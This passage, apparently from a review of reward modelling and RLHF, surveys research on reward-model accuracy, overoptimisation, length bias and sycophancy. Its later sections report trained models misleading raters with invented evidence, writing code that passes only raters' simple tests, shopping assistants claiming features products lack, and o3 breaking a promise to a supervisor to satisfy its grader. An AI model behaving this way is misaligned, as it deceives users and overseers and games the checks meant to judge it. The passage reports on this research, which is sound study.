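Two things may explain why a model trained on preferences predicts correctness better than preference. People disagree about which reply they like, which limits how well any single score can predict their choices. Skywork's raters also had to look up facts and have code run before choosing, which is unusual for preference labels.

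More recently, *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often two reward models scored the winning reply higher in open conversation, using Arena votes with a clear winner. One is Arena's private model, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on more than five million human choices. The other is a public Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, built on Qwen3.

| Kind of prompt | Votes | Private reward model | Public reward model |
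|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

With samples of this size, the private model's figures could be off by about 4 to 6 points either way, so the differences between coding, expert knowledge and everyday requests are too small to interpret. The mathematics figure clearly differs from the other three. Voters may agree more often when one answer is right and the other wrong, though Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

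The public model's accuracy depends heavily on which replies are being compared. It scores 78.2% on RewardBench 2 and 82.6% on RM-Bench, where one reply is objectively better, but 70.6% on the older collection of human preferences. On the newer Arena coding votes, it does little better than chance.

Li and colleagues also ranked 18 leading language models by their performance on questions with known answers, then compared this ranking with Arena's public leaderboards. The rank correlations, where 1 would mean an identical order, were 0.76 for coding, 0.68 for mathematics and 0.70 for expert knowledge. Models that get more answers right tend to win more votes, but the rankings still differ. The correlation was lowest in mathematics, where votes were easiest to predict, possibly in part because the benchmarks used competition problems while Arena users asked their own questions.

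### Why a more accurate reward model may not train a better chatbot

Developers use accuracy on benchmarks to choose reward models, so it should predict how well the resulting system performs. It does predict performance in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 replies from a small open model, Tülu 3 8B, on seven standard tests. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the test results. Best-of-N sampling is close to what the benchmark measures, since in both cases the reward model picks from a fixed set of replies.

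Reinforcement learning gave a different result when the researchers trained the same open model with 17 of the reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and direct preference optimisation on the same preference data had raised that average to 60.3. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced roughly the same improvement as direct preference optimisation, so beyond a modest level, extra accuracy in the reward model improved the trained model little.

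Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. Their developers had built them on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, whereas the policy came from a separate round of instruction tuning on the same pretrained model. Even this difference reduced performance sharply, as did a mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used to train the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of simply downloading the top-scoring model.

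*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy alone doesn't make a reward model good for training. If a policy writes a good reply and a bad one equally often, each training step shifts it toward the good reply in proportion to the gap between their scores. A reward model that scores them 1.01 and 1.00 ranks them correctly, but the shift is only a hundredth as large as with one that scores them 2 and 1. The second can be better for training even if it misranks some other pairs. More generally, the paper proves that training is slow when the scores of the policy's own replies vary too little. Because that variation depends on what the policy writes, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

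Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, though misranking two replies that the policy almost never writes should barely matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some mistakes can even speed up learning, and proposes measures of accuracy that weight mistakes by the harm they do. These measures usually predicted the trained model's quality better than ordinary accuracy, but their correlation with it was sometimes still weak.

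Training a policy against a reward model can also expose weaknesses that a fixed set of replies doesn't. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same language model with two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar benchmark scores. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its rewards by writing longer replies, whereas length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition.

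Other researchers report that a better benchmark can predict training results. *Probing Preference Representations* reports a strong correlation between reinforcement learning results and its probes of six dimensions, such as correctness and helpfulness. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores predict the quality of trained policies much better than other benchmarks do. For RM-Bench, the correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench, but the calculation used only four reward models and neither figure was statistically significant. These studies trained different policies and measured success on different tasks, so a benchmark that predicted well in one may not in another.

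### Quality that no checklist states

The comparisons so far have checked preferences against an answer key. The case for learning from preferences is strongest where nobody can write one. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of what people reward can be put into words.

The researchers collected 317 million existing judgments of 2.8 million texts instead of asking raters to make comparisons. The texts come from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humor. The judgments include upvotes on jokes, decisions to accept research papers, literary awards and the placement of articles on news homepages. The researchers used these judgments to build 42 tasks, such as predicting whether a paper won a prize.

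For each task they compared three predictors:

- **Programs:** code that checks a text automatically, for example by running a software change against its tests.
- **Programs and written criteria:** the same kind of code, plus criteria such as "no stumbles read aloud" that a language model applies to each text.
- **The full model:** a language model trained directly on the texts and judgments, which also sees the scores from the criteria.

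If the full model predicts people's judgments better than the criteria do, it has learned something that the criteria leave out. The researchers measured this with AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. For upvotes on Reddit stories, the written criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is therefore

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

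Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, although the figure for individual tasks fell as low as 72% in coding and 74% in mathematics. In humor, fiction and peer review, they captured 61–85%.

The paper places humor in the second group but also calls it highly articulable. These statements are consistent because humor is at the top of that group's range, with about 85% for upvotes on Reddit jokes, while fiction and peer review are near the bottom, at 61–66%. For humor, programs captured only 34% of what the written criteria did, the lowest share of any field. A language model can apply a criterion such as "misdirection and reveal" to a joke, but that criterion is hard to turn into code.

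Preference can depart far from correctness even in mathematics, where answers can be right or wrong. On a question-and-answer site for mathematics, automatic checks of formulas and proofs barely predicted which answer the questioner accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria, such as a brief and clear argument with no jumps, predicted it better, with an AUC of about 0.65. Questioners may still have cared about errors, because programs are poor at checking informal proofs, and if most of the competing answers were correct, the questioner could choose only on other grounds.

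### Could better criteria close the gap?

An obvious objection is that the researchers may have missed some criteria. They used four automatic methods to propose criteria over several rounds and then estimated how much a longer search could add, borrowing a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. The bound is

G · μ / (1 − μ)

Here G is the improvement in prediction from the last round, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round improved AUC by 0.004 and 20% of its proposals were new, everything still undiscovered should add at most 0.004 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.001. The formula follows if each further round adds μ times as much as the one before.

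The bound is reliable only if the search finds valuable criteria before minor ones, so overlooking a single important criterion could make the bound wrong. Spangher and colleagues tested it by stopping seven searches early at 30 points, and later improvements stayed within the bound in every case. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, with an estimated ceiling of 0.668. But automatic methods proposed or collected all the criteria, and no expert wrote a rubric for the study, so an experienced fiction editor might name a criterion that the search would never propose.

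Better-worded criteria and stronger judges didn't close the gap either. The researchers estimated that perfect wording would add at most 0.05 to AUC, and an ideal judge at most about 0.03.

Clues unrelated to quality, such as signs of when someone posted a story, could also inflate the full model's score. The researchers searched for such clues and corrected for them. For the Reddit stories, they estimated that accounting for every such clue would lower the full model's AUC to about 0.73. The written criteria would then capture about 72% of the predictable preference instead of 57%, so the size of the gap depends considerably on this correction.

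Two people then read texts that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a twist near the end, or an unusual idea. People can name these qualities but have trouble specifying them well enough for a language model to detect. Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge, which is what people know but can't put into words. They ruled out several other explanations for the gap, which is weaker evidence than observing such knowledge directly.

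### Losing the part that nobody wrote down

The unwritten part affects which text ranks first. Each predictor selected one text from groups in which people had chosen one over the others. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model matched the human choice more often than the written criteria did. The advantage was 17 percentage points for academic citations and about 6 for Reddit stories.

To see what might happen if developers trained on written criteria alone, the researchers had three language models write responses to existing prompts under six different instructions. They mixed these with human responses and had both predictors rank them all. On average, the full model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile in the criteria-based ranking, while the top-ranked response by the criteria was at the 60th percentile in the full model's ranking. Choosing by the full model therefore kept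 more of what the criteria reward than choosing by the criteria kept of what the full model rewards.

For one prompt, a request for a story about a necromancer, the criteria's top-ranked response was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with rising stakes and a payoff. The full model's top-ranked response was a first-person account with no dialogue and a distinctive voice. Each predictor ranked the other's top response around tenth out of 22.

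The researchers didn't ask readers which story they preferred, so the experiment shows only that the two predictors disagree in a lopsided way. Some lopsidedness is expected, because the full model uses the criteria's scores but not the reverse. The researchers also didn't train a language model on either score, so whether training on written criteria produces duller stories is untested.

The underlying data have limits too. Upvotes and citations partly measure attention, and a project's maintainers may accept a software change because it suits their priorities. The human judgments concern texts written for publication or an online community, so they don't show what a chatbot user wants from a reply.

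### What experts and crowds reward

In the same data, written criteria captured more of the preference behind experts' selections, such as prizes and editors' picks, than behind community votes. For fiction, the criteria left no gap for lists of the best stories but a 43% gap for Reddit upvotes. For academic papers the differences were small, with criteria capturing 64% of the predictable preference for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The gap tended to grow with the number of people involved in each judgment (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks).

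Experts and crowds also seem to value partly different things. The researchers ranked criteria by how well each predicted paper prizes, then by how well each predicted citations, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.47. But the people who cite papers are also researchers, so this isn't strictly a comparison of experts with lay people. The comparisons for fiction and jokes are limited too, because editors and online voters mostly judged different texts.

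With chatbot replies, the clearest differences so far between crowdworkers and experts concern errors. For example, crowdworkers missed errors in assertive replies that Hosking and colleagues caught. Some of this difference may arise because crowdworkers lack time and tools, more than because they lack expertise.

To test how much tools help raters, Liu, Zeng and colleagues took a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks and trained it further on labels collected in three ways. When raters saw only the conversation and the two replies, the average rose by 0.4 points. When they also got notes on what a good answer to that prompt needed, it rose by 1.1. Under the full protocol, which let them use search engines and AI assistants and required them to check facts and code, it rose by 3.2.

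The raters worked on a different set of comparisons each time. Differences between the sets could account for gains of up to 0.6 points, so only the largest gain is clearly due to the method. The benchmarks used to measure success mostly reward correctness, so the result doesn't show that the protocol captured people's tastes better.

Checking helps only with the parts of a reply that someone can look up. A pilot would be a better judge than a crowdworker of whether an airliner can fly on one engine. But a nervous flyer would be a better judge of whether a sympathetic opening is calming, which the pilot may find unnecessary. Similarly, a doctor can spot a dangerous omission in a medical reply, but only the patient knows whether the explanation was clear. A study that had experts and the intended readers score the same replies would need to record judgments of correctness separately from judgments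 of tone and clarity, because an expert's overall preference would mix knowledge with taste.

### Replacing preferences with rubrics and checks

Developers could train on rubrics instead of preference data if written criteria captured everything that matters. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compared rubric-based judging with a preference-trained reward model on three reward-model benchmarks. The preference-trained model, from Skywork, averaged 90.3. A language model judge averaged 87.0 without a rubric, 87.2 with rubrics learned by the paper's method, and 78.5 with rubrics it wrote itself.

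A poor rubric can be worse than none, because it directs the judge's attention to the listed items and away from a sound overall impression. Scores also differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. On precise instructions in RewardBench 2, learned rubrics scored 81.9 and the Skywork model scored 64.1. On safety, the rubrics scored 72.4 and the Skywork model scored 96.7, partly because its developers had trained it on preference data made for safety.

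Preferences are easiest to replace when instructions are precise. A program can confirm every time that a reply avoids the letter u, while the best reward model in the table above picked the compliant reply only about two-thirds of the time. A verifiable reward also works for mathematics with a known final answer, where it removes the risk that a well-presented wrong solution wins. But it gives no credit for a clear explanation, which seems to be much of what people reward on the mathematics site.

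Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring the gap for each task before choosing a method. Rubrics probably suffice where the gap is small, but where it is large, the researchers suggest finding better ways to learn from people's actual choices or leaving the judgment to people. They also suggest dividing a task into parts that can be written down and parts that can't. For the frightened traveller, a rubric could require the correct fact about engines and forbid false promises, and nervous flyers could then choose between the replies that pass. This would rule out comforting falsehoods while still letting the flyers prefer a cool reply if that helped them.

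## What happens when a model is trained on the score

In most of the tests so far, a reward model scored existing replies. During training, the policy writes new ones, so researchers have to track the reward model's score, human readers' approval, and quality by an outside standard such as correctness.

If the score rises while people like the replies less, the reward model has mispredicted what its raters prefer. If the score and approval both rise while correctness doesn't, the raters are approving wrong answers, and a reward model that copied their judgment perfectly would also score those answers highly. Optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pushes the policy toward a higher score, determines how much damage either error does.

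### A reward model in place of people

Following quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always choosing the reply it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured the gold score of its replies.

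The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

R is the gain in gold score, and a and b are numbers fitted to each experiment. A larger a makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger b makes it start falling sooner.

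For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on N and equals ln N − (N − 1)/N. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1 and b is 0.25. Picking the best of 16 replies gives d = 1.35 and a gain of 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.00 when N is about 148 and drops to 0.66 by N = 60,000. Stopping at 16 replies would give a developer most of the benefit and avoid the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, and the curve then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

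The decline is gentler under reinforcement learning because ln d grows more slowly than d. Reinforcement learning also moves the policy much further from the starting model to get the same gain, so the same KL divergence represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. Compared at equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

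Larger proxies and more data generally led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model as a smaller one's. Penalising the policy for drifting from the starting model had an effect like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warned that the result for the penalty may depend on their training settings.

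Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, the gold score and the noise both follow bell curves, and the noise has a third of the gold score's variance. Then, on average, the gold score rises 3 points for every 4 points gained on the proxy, however high the proxy score goes. A decline requires a different kind of error, for instance one that grows as the replies become less like those in the proxy's training data.

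The gold model also leaves out much of the inconsistency in human preferences. It gives each reply one fixed score, while human raters make careless choices and change their minds from one day to the next. Because it was trained on human choices, it has its own biases. If its raters overvalued confident wording, the gold model would score that wording too highly, and a policy that used more of it would seem to improve. The falling curves therefore show the combined effect of the proxy's errors and optimisation pressure, but not the raters' errors.

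### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard for methods that update the policy directly from preference pairs, such as direct preference optimisation. The curve that describes overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting the objective for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

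Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from an idealised model in which the true values of replies are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the average gain can't exceed

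σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the share of all possible replies that would suit a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Even someone who knew the exact value of each suitable reply could do no better than pick the best, and the best of n draws from a bell curve lies at most about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average.

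If p is 1% and developers collect 100,000 comparisons, the data limits the gain to about 3.9 standard deviations. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises that limit only to about 4.5. The formula also suggests that K, the limit on how far the policy can move, should be about ln(pM), since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Using ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth of the peak score. The pattern also held when noisy labelling changed about a third of the choices. However, the researchers only selected or reweighted replies from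 an unchanged model, and left training a policy and using human preferences for future work.

A better match with the gold standard doesn't guarantee better training either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied reward models that read two stories and write a verdict instead of giving a score. The 32-billion-parameter gold judge had learned from Reddit votes on stories and agreed with 79% of the votes held back from training. This judge supplied the labels for smaller judges, some of which gave a verdict immediately while others reasoned first.

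At every size, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with the reasoning judges had a lower peak gold rating. One reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge on 83.2% of a fixed set of pairs. The policy trained with it reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At that point in training, a policy trained with the original version of the same judge, which agreed on only 60.0% of the pairs, had a rating of 542.

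The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be responsible. A limited check using another judge as the standard was inconclusive. The gold judge was trained only on stories written by people, so its verdicts on the policies' later stories might be wrong. Raychev and colleagues therefore present their ranking as relative to that judge, not as a measure of human opinion.

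### How much of the improvement was length

Developers who noticed that RLHF made replies longer often treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the increase in score after training came from length alone. They grouped replies whose lengths differed by no more than 20 tokens, then compared scores before and after training within each group. Any gain within a group couldn't be due to the model writing longer replies.

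They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

A reply of exactly the target length L gets a reward of 1, and a reply half as long gets 0.5. The table compares policies trained on this formula with policies trained on a reward model. Win rates are against the starting model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Score gain not due to length | Win rate with reward model | Win rate with length formula |
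|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | Human raters | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions) | Upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversation) | Generated automatically | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length formula worked about as well as the learned reward models, but this doesn't mean that people care only about length, because the win rates came from language models simulating human raters. Singhal and colleagues warn that these simulated raters may be biased toward longer replies.

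Training on the length formula changed more than the length of replies. On WebGPT, it produced replies averaging 118 tokens, compared with 230 from ordinary RLHF. Picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model gave longer replies, at 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model mattered, because it discourages padding replies with repetition and may have pushed the model toward more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

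Most of the problem arose in the reward models. Human ratings and upvotes favoured longer replies only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length (0.72 on WebGPT). When the researchers rebalanced the WebGPT data so that length no longer helped predict which reply raters chose, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, so it had evidently learned little besides length from those raters. Penalising length during training or leaving out long replies reduced the growth in length, but sometimes the training then failed to raise the score.

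The experiment used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and the newer reward models described earlier can penalise padding rather than reward it. It still shows that a policy's win rate can rise substantially when the reward model has not learned much about quality.

### Wrong answers that raters approved

The studies above used models as judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead had people check replies from before and after training, on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program that had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average.

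The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. The raters earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the policy they were judging.

| Task | Reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters approved |
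|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model trained on human judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. To keep the comparison fair, the last column includes only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. Raters didn't try less hard on programs from the trained policy. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

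Before training, wrong answers in the reading task often contradicted themselves or quoted irrelevant evidence. After training, the policy argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The trained policy's programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

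Wen and colleagues had watched raters check programs with two or three simple tests. They imitated this habit in the programming reward, which used no rater's choices. The results therefore show what can happen when training rewards a shortcut that raters also use, but not that a reward model learned the shortcut from preference data.

### When the same training improved accuracy

The reading result has a more serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the policy had received only the first 482 tokens of each passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was true.

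When Chandna and colleagues reran the original version with the Arena-trained reward model, the trained policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, and its accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer base model, Llama 3.1, and prompted the policy to reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

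A further test isolated the effect of the missing text by keeping the newer model and the reasoning prompt but cutting the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the story. But the change of model or prompt also mattered, because accuracy no longer fell as the score rose, as it had in the original setup.

Wen and colleagues defend their design in a version of the critique posted on LessWrong. They point out that popular training software often truncates text, and that many companies can't afford to train on long passages. They hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source. That is a realistic problem, but their own raters had the passage, though only for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the raters it stood in for.

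The critics checked only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study, so it remains unknown how often hurried raters would have approved the 28% of answers that were still wrong. For the programming task, they found that the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect. Their result shows that a reward model trained on ordinary votes can improve accuracy substantially when both models can reach the correct answer, which makes answering correctly an easier way to raise the score than inventing evidence.

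Wen and colleagues also rewarded correctness directly. Correctness rose, and raters approved wrong answers much less often than they did after training on the imperfect rewards, but approval barely increased and in some cases fell. In the reading task, the reward covered only the choice of answer, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and left many raters unsure.

Other researchers have replaced raters with automatic checks of factual claims. *EvidenceRL* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which preferences based on such a check outperformed human labels. But rewarding only correct answers can make a model less honest about what it doesn't know. *TruthRL* (2025) found that conventional training raised accuracy slightly while greatly increasing the number of false answers, because the model stopped admitting uncertainty. It proposes this target instead:

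truthfulness = w₁ · correct + w₂ · abstained − w₃ · false

The three terms are the shares of questions that the model answers correctly, declines to answer and answers falsely, and the weights set how much each share matters. If a false answer loses as many points as a correct one earns, and abstaining earns none, the model faces the same choice as the players in the trivia game described earlier. It should abstain when its answer is more likely wrong than right. If false answers lost no points, it would always guess. The penalty for false answers makes this kind of reward favor caution, independently of raters' taste in tone.

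### Training for a satisfied customer

Giving a model all the facts doesn't help if its reward depends on pleasing someone who can't see them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping assistants trained to maximise users' immediate satisfaction. The user wanted a product with a particular feature but could see only the price. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unclear. A language model then classified what the assistant told the user.

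| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained assistant was more accurate only when the news was good. Because the three situations were equally common, the overall share of replies that matched the assistant's information fell from about 71% to 44%.

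Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's "beliefs" from the probabilities it gave to answers when asked directly about the feature. These estimates still tracked the facts fairly well after training, so the model had mostly kept the information but stopped reporting it. Even a reward model that predicted customers' immediate reactions perfectly would encourage this behavior, but collecting feedback after customers had used the product might fix it.

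The results also show that approval does not always favor caution. In the second situation, the honest reply was "I don't know whether it has that feature," and training reduced it from 62.3% of replies to 9.7%. A contractor with time to look up the product might give different feedback from a hopeful customer.

### Confidence after training on agreement

Training that rewards approval might also affect a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time when it is 80% confident, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Expected calibration error averages such gaps across levels of confidence, weighting each level by how often it occurs.

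*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether calibration suffers when a model learns to agree. One copy of Qwen3-8B earned 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. It could earn up to 0.5 more for words that expressed certainty. A second copy was trained on ordinary trivia answers, and a third had no extra training.

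On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the calibration error was 9.7 points without extra training, 9.9 after training on the trivia and 10.3 after training on agreement. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so despite the title, the experiment found no collapse. Accuracy barely changed, at 55.6%, 53.9% and 54.9%.

The result doesn't show that calibration is safe, either. The training was short, and before it began, the model had corrected the planted error in two of the three sampled cases Sahoo examined. The study also measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. A model could start writing "definitely" in its replies, which is all readers would see, without changing those probabilities. The reward was also a fixed rule for agreeing with errors, whereas human raters reward agreement much less consistently, and often because the user is right.

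### Learning what the grader wants

A policy could also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whatever users or developers want. This is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the behavior developers intend, such a policy behaves identically to one that does what they intend.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users' by changing what the model believed those preferences were. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the model on different sets of them. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewarded compact list-building code while users preferred explicit loops. The other set reversed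 the two preferences. If the first copy then writes the compact form 80% of the time and the second 30%, the model favors the grader's preference by 50 percentage points.

The grader's and users' preferences need to be opposed because a helpful model that learns only what the grader likes may reasonably infer that users like it too. When tested on models trained to please a known party, the method identified that party in most cases, although a model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader's preferences on three of four tests.

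They then applied it to four stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the conflict was between two of those other parties, the results changed comparatively little. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

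Another experiment used documents about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

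In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewards. The late version had broken the promise at a similarly high rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task didn't make it more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep the promise, even though the documents described its developers as preferring that it finish the task. A test on falsifying records showed a similar pattern.

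This failure could occur even if the raters were unbiased and the reward model predicted them perfectly. The policy could still learn to pursue the grader's approval, and the problem would appear only when the policy's beliefs about the grader changed or when nobody was grading. Højmark and colleagues argue that prolonged optimisation encourages this pursuit of approval, because satisfying the grader is rewarded in nearly every training task. They tested several other explanations for the trend, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and none accounted for it.

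The grader in the documents was an automatic judge of code, so the experiment doesn't show that training on human preferences has the same effect. The same method could test this for tone. One copy of a chatbot would be trained on documents saying that its grader scores neutral replies higher while its users prefer warm ones, and another copy on documents saying the opposite. If each copy answered the frightened traveller in the tone its grader was said to favour, the chatbot's usual tone would partly reflect its beliefs about what is rewarded, which might not match what raters actually chose.

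## Whether warm or cold replies are more accurate

Training a chatbot to use a warm or cold tone might also change how often its replies are right. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this by training five language models to write more warmly and then checking their answers. The models learned from rewritten example replies, without raters or a reward model, so the experiment shows how training for a tone affects accuracy, but not which tone raters reward.

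### Training models to be warmer

The researchers took 1,617 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared online. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies to express more empathy, validate the user's feelings and sound more informal, without changing the facts or meaning. They checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on the warmer conversations.

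The researchers measured warmth by using GPT-2, a small, older language model, to calculate how much more probable a reply is after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". All five models became warmer by this measure, and human raters also found their replies warmer.

The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions, with GPT-4o grading the answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. These figures mostly exclude refusals, so they provide little evidence about whether warmth changes how often a model refuses to answer.

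The researchers also added personal statements to the questions, or had the user express belief in a wrong answer, for example that London is the capital of France. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals, averaged over all models and tests.

| What the user's message added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
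| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the comparison that included beliefs, warm models made 6.8 points more errors even when the user stated no belief or emotion, so a greater tendency to agree explains only roughly 4 points of the 11-point gap for wrong beliefs.

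If a frightened traveller added that an airliner surely can't fly on one engine, the message would combine an emotion with a wrong belief. That combination has the largest gap in the table. A warm model would be more likely to agree, giving the traveller a false and alarming answer. The researchers tested sadness, anger and happiness but not fear, so the size of the effect here is uncertain.

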